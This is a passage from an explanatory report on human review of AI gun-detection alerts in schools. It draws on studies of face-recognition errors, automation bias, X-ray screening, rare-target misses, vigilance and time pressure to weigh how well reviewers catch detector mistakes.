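| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

(The middle percentage follows from the published d′ and criterion.)

The volunteers also recognized only 67 percent of the true matches. They leaned toward answering "different people", perhaps because three quarters of the pairs showed different people.

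Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers detected about 79 percent of false matches at the strictest setting, down from about 91 percent. The share they missed therefore more than doubled, but they mistakenly write in their discussion that detection dropped by more than half.

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some algorithms' mistakes were harder for volunteers to catch. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from the third and 29 percent from the fourth. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' own error rates would have missed this difference. The researchers suggest that some algorithms may rely on the same facial features as people do, and so mistake the same pairs of strangers for one person.

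A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer false matches after review. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. At the loosest threshold it wrongly matches 1,000 of them, and reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would accept about 90. At a threshold of one in 100,000 it wrongly matches 10, and reviewers would accept about 2. Review removes a smaller share of the errors at the strict threshold because the software has already ruled out the pairs that are easiest to tell apart.

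A gun detector that learned to ignore umbrellas would similarly leave its reviewers with harder false alarms, such as replica pistols and clarinets held like rifles. The face study only suggests this, because it changed thresholds and did not upgrade any software. But it cites Clothier and colleagues (2024), who found that newer face-recognition algorithms can make human review harder.

The volunteers had sharp, evenly lit photographs and as much time as they wanted. They also didn't see the software's result, although it had matched every pair they judged. A school's reviewer has none of these advantages. But the researchers deliberately chose the hardest pairs in each band, and trained staff would probably do better than volunteers.

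### When people know what the machine decided

Two of the same researchers had already tested the effect of showing people a verdict. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the right answer. The results cover 343 people.

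| | Told "same" | No label | Told "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers wrongly accepted as a match | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| True matches recognized | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The label moved the criterion by 0.22, while the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. People who read "same person" could apparently tell faces apart as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a match. The average rating moved by about 0.4 of a step on the seven-point scale. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" of a match, but that is true only near the middle of the scale.

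For a gun alert, the useful comparison is between the "same" label and no label, because reviewers never receive an alert that says "no gun". The criterion differs by only 0.11 between these two conditions, and the margins of error overlap. If the very good reviewer in the worked example lowered the criterion by 0.11, false dispatches would rise from 20 to about 26 per 1,000 alerts, and the share of real guns confirmed would rise from 95 to 96 percent. Occasional shared errors would do far more harm than this shift.

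The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's judgment (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent). In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff verify alerts before the district's staff receive them, so the first human check may bias the second, just as the software may bias the first. At Kenwood, however, the district's reviewers cancelled the alert even though Omnilert's staff had verified it.

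Random labels can't show whether people would catch the errors of a system they have good reason to trust. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people a simulated face-recognition system that was usually right. In one test, it made mistakes only on pairs of faces that people judged correctly more than 89 percent of the time on their own, yet participants still often failed to correct it. Difficulty therefore can't be the main explanation, and this is probably the clearest evidence of automation bias in face matching.

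But the same participants also overruled many of the system's correct decisions. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found this even with software that made no errors on the 160 pairs in their test. They told 110 participants that the software had been over 99.9 percent accurate on earlier pairs, yet none of them scored 100 percent, as they would have by always copying its answers. The term "automation bias" therefore describes only the pairs on which people trusted the machine too much, and they also trusted it too little on others.

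Reviewers seem more likely to adopt the machine's errors when they are unsure of their own answers. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge each pair of faces alone, see the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but on the pairs the system got wrong, it fell by between about a third and nearly half of its starting level. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of cases where they had first been guessing, but in only 7 percent where they had felt certain.

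The faces had disappeared before participants saw the verdict, so they could only decide whether to believe it. Someone reviewing a gun alert can look at the image again, though that helps little if the image is grainy. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the faces. Reviewers may likewise rely on the software most when an image is dark and distant, which is also when the software has the least evidence to work with.

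What people are told about a system's accuracy also affects how much they follow it. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students worked with software that was about 93 percent accurate throughout. At different times they were told that it was 95 percent accurate, that it was 70 percent accurate, or that its accuracy was unknown. They did much worse on pairs where the software's advice was wrong, partly because software tends to fail on pairs that people also find hard. But wrong advice hurt their performance less when they were told the software was 70 percent accurate. The software and its errors were the same in each case, so the students must have made some of their mistakes by following it. They also benefited slightly less from correct advice when they were given the lower figure.

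A gun-detection company that convinces its reviewers that its detector is highly accurate could therefore make them worse at catching the detector's errors. It could instead tell them what share of recent alerts were false.

The form of the software's verdict can also change how readily people report a match. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants only "match" or "mismatch" and others a similarity score. Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", even before they saw the software's answer. Those who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold. Scores for gun alerts would help in the same way only if they were as trustworthy as this software's.

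### Arrests that began with a face match

Edakoth and colleagues cite news reports of face-recognition systems misidentifying three people, in Detroit, London and New York. The Detroit and New York cases ended in wrongful arrests.

In the best-known Detroit case, police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. According to The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), software had matched a poor still from the shop's security video to his driver's license photograph. The police showed a lineup of six photographs, including that one, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

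The person who nominally confirmed the match used the same evidence as the software. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for faces like the one in the video, so whoever it found was likely to look like the thief. The person, who knew the thief only from that video, was then asked to pick the best likeness. A reviewer of gun alerts who judges only an object's outline also reuses the software's evidence.

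In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face-recognition search led them to put his photograph in a lineup and the victim chose him. Press reports say he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had originally described. The software had not used his height and weight, and police could have checked them against her description in a minute.

Neither arrest was rushed. The Detroit theft took place in 2018, more than a year before the arrest, so investigators had far longer than the seconds that gun-detection companies advertise. More time would not have helped unless they had used it to look for different evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

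We can't tell from these cases how often investigators accept a wrong match, because when a detective sees that a match is the wrong person and closes the file, there is no arrest to report.

### What X-ray screeners do with an automated warning

Airport screeners are closer to gun reviewers in one important respect, which is that most of the alarms they see are false. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on simulated cabin bags. Software drew red frames around anything that might be explosive, and the screeners decided whether each bag needed a search. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research center that ran the study, gives the results for three versions of the software:

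| Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms that screeners treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The software helped most with the threats that screeners were worst at detecting. They already recognized complete bombs well from the wires, detonators and batteries, and the frames added little. Bare explosives have none of these parts and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. The two versions of the software that distinguished explosives from harmless material well helped screeners a great deal with these.

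Screeners were also good at removing false alarms. The first version flagged four times as many harmless bags as the others, but screeners cleared most of these, and the final false-alarm rate was about the same for all three. But they also dismissed about half of that version's correct alarms about bare explosives. The software flagged 86 percent of explosives on its own, but did worse on bare explosives when screeners checked its alarms.

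CASRA points out that the screeners did not dismiss alarms at random, since they accepted more of the correct ones than the false ones. Overall, though, the last two columns of the table are similar. When about 30 percent of alarms were real, screeners treated roughly 30 percent as real. They may have learned how many alarms to believe without always being able to tell which ones were real.

This helps to reconcile the X-ray results with those from face matching. The face-recognition systems were right more than 90% of the time, and people accepted their errors. The X-ray alarms were mostly wrong, and screeners dismissed correct ones. In both tasks people seem to have based their trust on the machine's overall accuracy, which is sensible but doesn't show whether it is right in a particular case. Gun alerts are much more like the X-ray alarms. A reviewer who has cancelled hundreds of false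 gun alerts may therefore be more likely to dismiss a real gun than to approve the next false alarm without checking it properly, unless the employer has told reviewers to forward anything doubtful, as ZeroEyes' co-founder describes.

A frame can also draw attention away from a threat. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 99 professional screeners. In some bags that contained a gun or a knife, the software framed a harmless item instead of the weapon. Screeners missed more knives when this happened. The researchers had expected the distraction to matter for items that are hard to see on an X-ray, and knives are harder to see than guns.

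Gun-detection software draws the same kind of box. If it frames an umbrella while another student in the picture is holding a pistol, a reviewer might correctly recognize the umbrella and cancel the alert without noticing the pistol. Omnilert's magnified view could make this mistake more likely, because it enlarges the umbrella and may cut out the other student. The situation must be very rare, but reviewers could easily guard against it by glancing at the whole frame before cancelling.

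### Are people and machines better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Losses were typical when people made decisions, and results were more promising when they created something, such as a text.

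Those experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them is old. Newer software is more accurate, and if this pattern holds, people should find it harder to improve on its results. Later face-matching experiments are mostly consistent with this. In Hua and colleagues' 2025 study, participants were right only 78.9 percent of the time when using a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found that letting people ask for the software's advice only when they wanted it made no difference to their overall accuracy.

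People could have done much better with the same information. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) compared people's results with several mathematical models of combining a person's judgment with a machine's. The results came closest to the models that used the information least efficiently. According to Mueller and colleagues, the paper reanalyzed Carragher and Hancock's data, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

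Some people do well, though the averages don't show it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* identified a relatively skilled subgroup who did better with the system's help than either could alone. In the study that varied the software's stated accuracy, about a third of the 94 students were more accurate than the software even in the part of the test they did without its help. This is some reason to choose reviewers by testing them on the task itself. But each of those scores came from only 48 pairs, so a few students probably beat the software by luck.

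### Does a gate before dispatch have to meet that standard?

A vendor could fairly object that a reviewer and detector together shouldn't have to outperform the better of the two working alone. Nobody is proposing that a person watch 7,000 cameras alone, and the detector alone would send police to almost nothing but false alarms. Having a person review alerts before dispatch is worthwhile if the results are better than they would be without the review.

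The objection is largely right. Suppose a person judges 80 percent of cases correctly, regardless of the software's output. If that person can overrule face-recognition software that is right 92 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 80 percent. If the same person reviews gun alerts of which 0.2 percent are real, accuracy rises from 0.2 to 80 percent, because the alerts leave far more room for improvement. Experiments in which people worsen the results of highly accurate software therefore don't show that reviewing gun alerts is futile.

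However, a reviewer who cancelled every alert would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Human review also has to forward alerts about real guns, and it has to work better than raising the detection threshold, which the weak reviewer in the earlier calculations failed to do.

The X-ray experiment shows how requiring a person to confirm each alarm can reduce false alarms but also let threats through. Without the screeners, the first version of the software would have sent 86 percent of bare explosives and one in five harmless bags to a search. If only flagged bags could be searched and screeners dismissed half of the correct alarms, about 43 percent of the explosives would be searched. An airport would want to know how much a search costs before deciding whether that was an improvement.

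A gate also removes the screeners' greatest benefit, which was catching bombs that the software missed. The third version of the software flagged only 21 percent of explosives, yet screeners working with it found at least 79 percent of the complete bombs, because they looked at every bag and could stop one that the software had passed. Gun reviewers whose screens stay blank until the software raises an alert can't do this. If the X-ray screeners had seen only flagged bags, they would have caught at most about 21 percent of the bombs, however skilled they were.

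CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of the alarms are real, airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag to a second check, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives. This avoids relying on the judgment that went wrong in the experiment, and delays the passenger by a few minutes. The same rule for gun alerts would send police to all 998 harmless scenes in the worked example. A school therefore needs a reviewer who can cancel alerts more than an airport does, but if the reviewer wrongly cancels one, there may be no later check to catch the mistake.

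## What do rare threats, long shifts and repeated false alarms do to reviewers?

Most of the experiments described so far were short and showed people plenty of targets. Someone reviewing gun alerts may go weeks without seeing a real gun, while working long shifts and cancelling hundreds of false alarms. Even a well-rested reviewer can miss a gun because guns are rare, and shorter shifts would not prevent those misses.

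### When the target hardly ever appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects, much like X-rayed luggage. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

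Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that false alarms fell at the same time. Mostly, the volunteers had begun to require more evidence before reporting a target. People in such experiments also tend to stop searching sooner, but that should matter less for gun alerts because the detector draws a box around the suspicious object.

Experts also miss more threats when threats are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15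 cancers missed in the clinic.

The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the study session, a difference that could be due to chance. If these rates are taken at face value, the radiologists' criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic, but their sensitivity (d′) was also lower, at 1.37 instead of 1.79. Rarity may not explain all of both changes, since a busy clinic differs from a research session in other ways. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that they could not realistically fill a real clinic with cancer cases.

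A stricter criterion is often sensible when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer moves from a queue in which half the alerts show guns to one in which 2 in 1,000 do. If the harm done by each kind of error stays the same, the reviewer should require evidence 499 times as strong before confirming an alert. This leads to more misses but prevents a great many false dispatches. Reviewers become too strict if they require more evidence than the harm of a missed gun can justify.

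### How rare are guns among the alerts?

Guns are much more common in the alerts a reviewer sees than in the camera footage as a whole. In the worked example, a gun appears in about one in 450,000 scenes but in 2 of every 1,000 alerts. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that radiologists see a similar change when they move from routine screening to patients with a suspicious first scan.

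But 2 in 1,000 is still very low, below the three or four cancers per 1,000 women that Wolfe says routine breast screening finds in North America. If Baltimore County's school district gets a dozen alerts a day, as the Kenwood students' lawyer says, and 2 in 1,000 are real, its staff would see a real gun about once every six weeks.

The effective rate also depends on what reviewers have to confirm. If a district also wants to be alerted to replicas and water guns, "confirm" will be the right answer more often, and its reviewers may be less inclined to cancel every alert.

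There is little evidence on targets as rare as those in the worked example. The best comes from a computer game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew on millions of trials from the game, far more than a laboratory could run. However, the players were looking for many kinds of item at once, some fairly common, while a gun reviewer looks for one kind.

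Individual results also vary widely around the average. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an earlier experiment with 40 people in which eight found every rare target and three found none.

### What the 2026 meta-analysis found

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where 40 to 60 percent of images contained a target against searches where only 1 to 30 percent did. The effects below are in standard deviations. A positive number means a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity when targets were rare.

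| | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Lower sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra strictness with feedback after every image | 0.97 | 0.08 to 1.86 |
| Extra strictness with feedback after each block of images | −0.14 | −0.55 to 0.27 |
| Extra strictness per percentage point of difference in prevalence | 0.054 | 0.013 to 0.096 |

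The criterion effect is very large. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, about 96 percent of those looking for rare targets were stricter than the average person looking for common ones. The effect varied so much between studies that Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a shift anywhere between 0.10 and 3.50. They found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals, or between X-rayed bags and medical images.

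Sensitivity, measured as d′, hardly changed, but this could hide a small loss. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that X-ray images with a threat seem to vary more than those without, whereas d′ assumes that both kinds vary equally. If so, d′ rises slightly when people become more reluctant to report a threat, even if they are no better at telling threats from harmless items. That rise could offset a slight decline in their ability.

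Feedback after every image made the criterion shift larger, presumably because people who are repeatedly told that "no target" was correct learn how rare targets are. Feedback after a whole block of images had no clear effect, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

The result for feedback is less certain than the main finding. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of what might change the size of the two effects, and about one would be statistically significant by chance. Two were significant, the ones for feedback and for the difference in prevalence. But the researchers had predicted both, and several experiments that directly compared searches with and without feedback also support the feedback result.

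Smaller studies also reported larger criterion shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They also left out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data. The true shift could be smaller than 1.80, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

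Most of the studies set the low prevalence rate between 2 and 5 percent, and the analysis excluded rates below 1 percent. The shift grew with the difference in prevalence, so gun alerts should produce a large shift.

Gun reviewers, however, get incomplete feedback. They may hear about it if they confirm a harmless alert and the police find no gun, but they will probably never know if they cancel a real one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report a target. Hearing only about false alarms might well make reviewers less willing to confirm alerts.

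### When people see more of something rare

Without feedback, rarity can also cause false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became scarce, people began calling some of the purple ones blue, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. If reviewers' idea of a gun widened in the same way, they would confirm more umbrellas and clarinets as guns during a long spell without real guns.

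In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 80 percent of displays in some blocks and 20 percent in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. Another 98 people received no feedback. When Ts were rare, they did not reliably miss more, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" start to wonder whether they are missing something.

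This is only a conference abstract, and its target, a T, appeared in a fifth of displays, far more often than guns appear among alerts. Withholding feedback had a milder effect in most of the other search experiments that Caruso and colleagues review. It removed the bias toward "no target" but did not reliably replace it with a bias toward "target". Concept change shows up more clearly when people classify one item at a time, as they did with the dots. Alert review also resembles that task, because the reviewer decides what a single boxed object is.

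Experience may also affect how reviewers respond when threats are rare. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but novices became more willing to report one. The difference was only just statistically significant. If it also applies to gun detection, a vendor's full-time analysts might miss more guns, while an assistant principal who sees an alert once a month might raise more false alarms.

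### Hours at the screen

Research on long periods of watching began in the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes and performed worst after about half an hour. Short breaks restored their performance. Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks and called it the vigilance decrement.

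*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes two common explanations for why performance falls over time. One is that paying attention uses up a limited mental resource, which would explain why performance falls faster when there is more to look at. The other is that monotony lets the mind wander. The decline would be a greater risk in a busy monitoring center under the first explanation, and in a quiet school security office under the second.

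Concerns about attention have shaped advice on school cameras for decades. Green (1999), in *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, warned that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. The warning is based on old experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, and applies to people watching live screens for hours. It is a good reason to have software monitor the cameras, but we can learn little from it about how well people judge an alert.

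European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they must take a 10-minute break or do other work. An airport security expert told researchers that the limit probably came from laboratory work on vigilance rather than tests with X-rayed bags.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser and two colleagues tested that limit by having professional screeners inspect simulated bags for 60 minutes. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Neither group's performance fell over the hour. The breaks reduced distress but did not affect accuracy. Screeners worked faster as time went on and became less inclined to report a threat after the first 20 minutes.

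Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month study at an international airport. They allowed 22 screeners to work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit. The airport's system projected images of fictional threats into some real bags and recorded whether screeners found them. Screeners in the longer sessions found a steady share of these threats at low and average workloads, and the share fell over time only when bags came quickly. (One coefficient in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since the abstract and text both describe a fall.) Screeners also sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on.

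Buser and colleagues summarize an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled, from 6 percent to 13 percent.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. Their results support this for screeners who can choose when to stop. Screeners in the longer group could end a session whenever they felt tired, and did so after about 35 minutes on average, so most of the data from the second half of the hour presumably came from people who felt alert. The results don't show that a company could safely keep a tired analyst at a screen for an hour.

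### Watching a screen or waiting for an alert?

In Mackworth's task, a moment's inattention was enough to miss a jump for good, whereas a gun alert stays on the screen until someone deals with it. ZeroEyes' analysts also have nothing to watch between alerts. The decline in detection that Mackworth found should therefore apply mainly to guards watching live cameras, and much less to people who answer occasional alerts.

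An alert queue can be busy enough to resemble X-ray screening only if it covers many cameras. If a dozen alerts a day reach Baltimore County's staff after Omnilert's monitoring has removed 96 percent, the software must flag about 300 objects a day. One person handling all of them would see about one every five minutes. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline above 5.4 a minute, and to receive alerts at that rate around the clock, that person would have to cover about 26 districts of the same size. Alerts probably bunch up when students arrive or leave, though, so a monitoring center could reach that rate for part of the day with far fewer districts.

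A dozen alerts spread over a working day would reach the district's own staff once every 40 minutes. The greater risk for them is being busy with something else when an alert arrives, rather than tiring of looking at pictures. A 20-minute limit on screen time would not reduce that risk.

### After hundreds of false alarms

People who have heard many false alarms may ignore the next one or respond late, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. It comes from reduced trust in the alarm, while the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, can occur without an alarm. The two are hard to separate in gun reviewers. If 99.8 percent of alerts are false, only 0.2 percent show a gun, and either effect could make a reviewer cancel alerts too quickly.

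The X-ray experiment with three versions of detection software helps separate the effect of rare threats from that of repeated false alarms. The published rates imply that about 8 or 9 percent of bags contained explosives whichever version screeners used, so rarity can't explain why they accepted a larger share of alarms from the version that was right most often. Some of that difference reflects good judgment, because that version gave them more real threats to accept. Bare explosives are hard to recognize, but distrust probably also contributed to screeners dismissing so many correct alarms about them.

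Air traffic control provides a counterexample. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths, about 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

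Those controllers were watching the traffic themselves, so they could judge a conflict without relying on the alert. A gun reviewer who sees only alerts can't do this. The alerts were also right more than half the time, a far better record than a gun detector is likely to have in a school. The study is good evidence that false alarms don't always wear people down, but it doesn't show what happens when nearly every alarm is false.

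The cry-wolf effect can also affect police, as Amanda Klinger warned after the Lawton Chiles lockdown. Human review should help, because officers never hear about the alerts that reviewers cancel. But reviewers still see every false alarm, so most of the risk moves from the police to the reviewers.

### Too strict or too lenient?

Rare threats and time on task both tend to make people less likely to report a threat, at least in X-ray screening. Distrust of the alarm has the same effect. An instruction to forward anything doubtful, such as the one ZeroEyes' co-founder described, encourages reviewers to report more. It might counteract the effect of rarity, but there's no reason to expect the two to cancel out exactly. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people may learn to be strict without realizing it, so an instruction might not fully correct this.

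The radiologists' criterion rose by 0.44 when cancer was rare. The table shows how a shift of that size in either direction would change the very good reviewer's results over 10,000 alerts, 20 of which show real guns, if sensitivity stayed the same.

| | Real guns confirmed | Real guns cancelled | False dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter by 0.44 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 63 |
| As in the worked example | 19 | 1 | 200 |
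| More lenient by 0.44 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 532 |

A company that published only the number of real guns it had confirmed would report about 18, 19 or 20, depending on how strict its reviewers were. Readers couldn't tell from those figures whether the reviewers had become too strict or too lenient. If the company also published its false dispatches, the strictest reviewer would look best by far, with 63 instead of 200 or 532, despite having cancelled the most alerts for real guns.

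## What happens when a review must take seconds?

Gun-detection companies advertise reviews that take only a few seconds. A longer look might keep police from being sent to a harmless scene, but it delays the response if the gun is real. How long a reviewer should look therefore depends on how much accuracy the extra seconds add and how much harm an attacker could do in that time.

### What the advertised seconds cover

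ZeroEyes uses the figure "3 to 5 seconds" for several different things. In a fact sheet about its operations center, the company says its analysts verify alerts that fast. In its Frequently Asked Questions, it gives the same time for dispatching an alert and for a process that includes phoning the customer's security team. In a 2026 press release, it counts the seconds "from detection", which leaves out any time the gun was in view before the software recognized it.

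All of these statements are worded "as fast as" or "as quickly as", so they describe the best case. A company could truthfully advertise three seconds even if its usual time were 40 seconds. Schools would learn more from the median time and the times for the slowest 5 percent of alerts, which probably include the pictures that are hardest to judge. ZeroEyes also warns that customers' networks are often the limiting factor and that a weak connection can cause delays.

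According to the fact sheet, the analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and whether others are at risk, and looks at other camera angles if there are any. An analyst might do this in five seconds when a man is carrying a rifle across an empty parking lot at noon, but probably not when the scene is a crowded hallway. If a clip from Omnilert lasts three seconds, watching it once takes all the time the company advertises for verification.

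All these times come from the companies. Neither the fact sheet nor the Frequently Asked Questions gives the number of alerts behind the figure or names an outside tester. Undark found no independent studies of these systems, so a school would be wise to time the process itself. It could warn the police but not the analysts, have an actor carry a replica past a camera, and record the time from when the replica comes into view until the 911 center's phone rings. The district's staff at Kenwood took one to two minutes to cancel their alert.

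### A model of quick decisions

Psychologists often describe fast choices with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine a reviewer looking at a dark object that is either a pistol or a phone. Each instant gives a slight, unreliable impression of one or the other, and the reviewer keeps a running total. On average, the total moves toward the right answer at a rate v, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The reviewer answers when the total reaches a bound, at a distance a from the starting point in either direction. With the noise set to 1:

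accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as av increases. A higher bound makes the reviewer slower and more accurate, because noise is less likely to carry the total to the wrong answer. The first three rows below are for a fairly clear picture, and the last two are for one that supplies evidence half as fast.

| Rate of evidence (v) | Bound (a) | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
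|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 5.43 |

The times are in arbitrary units, and how many seconds a unit lasts depends on the task. With the clear picture, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and 0.53 units of time. Raising it again to 1.5 adds only 7 points and 0.60 units. Reaching 99 percent accuracy would take 2.25 units in total.

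A poor picture lowers v. Halving v quadruples the time needed for the same accuracy, from 1.36 to 5.43 units. If a second camera could bring v back to 1, switching to it would save time as long as finding it took less than about 4 units. When the picture contains no useful evidence, v is zero, and the reviewer will be right half the time no matter how high the bound is.

The model overestimates how accurate a reviewer can become with a poor still picture. In the model, new evidence keeps arriving, so a patient reviewer can eventually reach any accuracy if v is above zero, but a blurry still soon stops providing new evidence.

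The model also describes single judgments that take a second or two, but opening a clip and finding another camera involve several such judgments, with searching in between. This version starts midway between the two bounds, which gives both errors equal weight. A reviewer told to forward anything doubtful would start closer to the "gun" bound and reach it sooner and more often, whether or not there was a gun.

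### What deadlines do to accuracy

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested 45 novices on X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. One group had 5 seconds for each image and the other had 10. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only a small part of it at a time, through a window they moved with a mouse.

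| | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Sensitivity | 1.96 | 2.81 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 3.2 s | 4.8 s |

The shorter limit made people worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones and less willing to report a weapon. They missed about 9 more weapons in every 100, but raised only 4 more false alarms in every 100 harmless bags. Some of the extra misses came from the experiment's rules, which counted running out of time as a "no threat" answer.

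The detector draws a box around the object, so reviewers of gun alerts have less searching to do, and the experiment probably exaggerates how much a deadline would harm their judgment of that object. It may be a better guide to what they would miss elsewhere in the image. Rieger and colleagues put 70 percent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well in any position, but with 5 seconds they did about 5 percentage points worse when the weapon was outside that quarter. A hurried reviewer might similarly overlook a pistol outside the box.

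In face matching, too, people are less accurate when they have only a few seconds. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) gave 80 students 200 pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed two different people. The students had to average 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds a pair, depending on the block. A gauge showed whether they were keeping up, so they could spend longer on a difficult pair and make up the time later.

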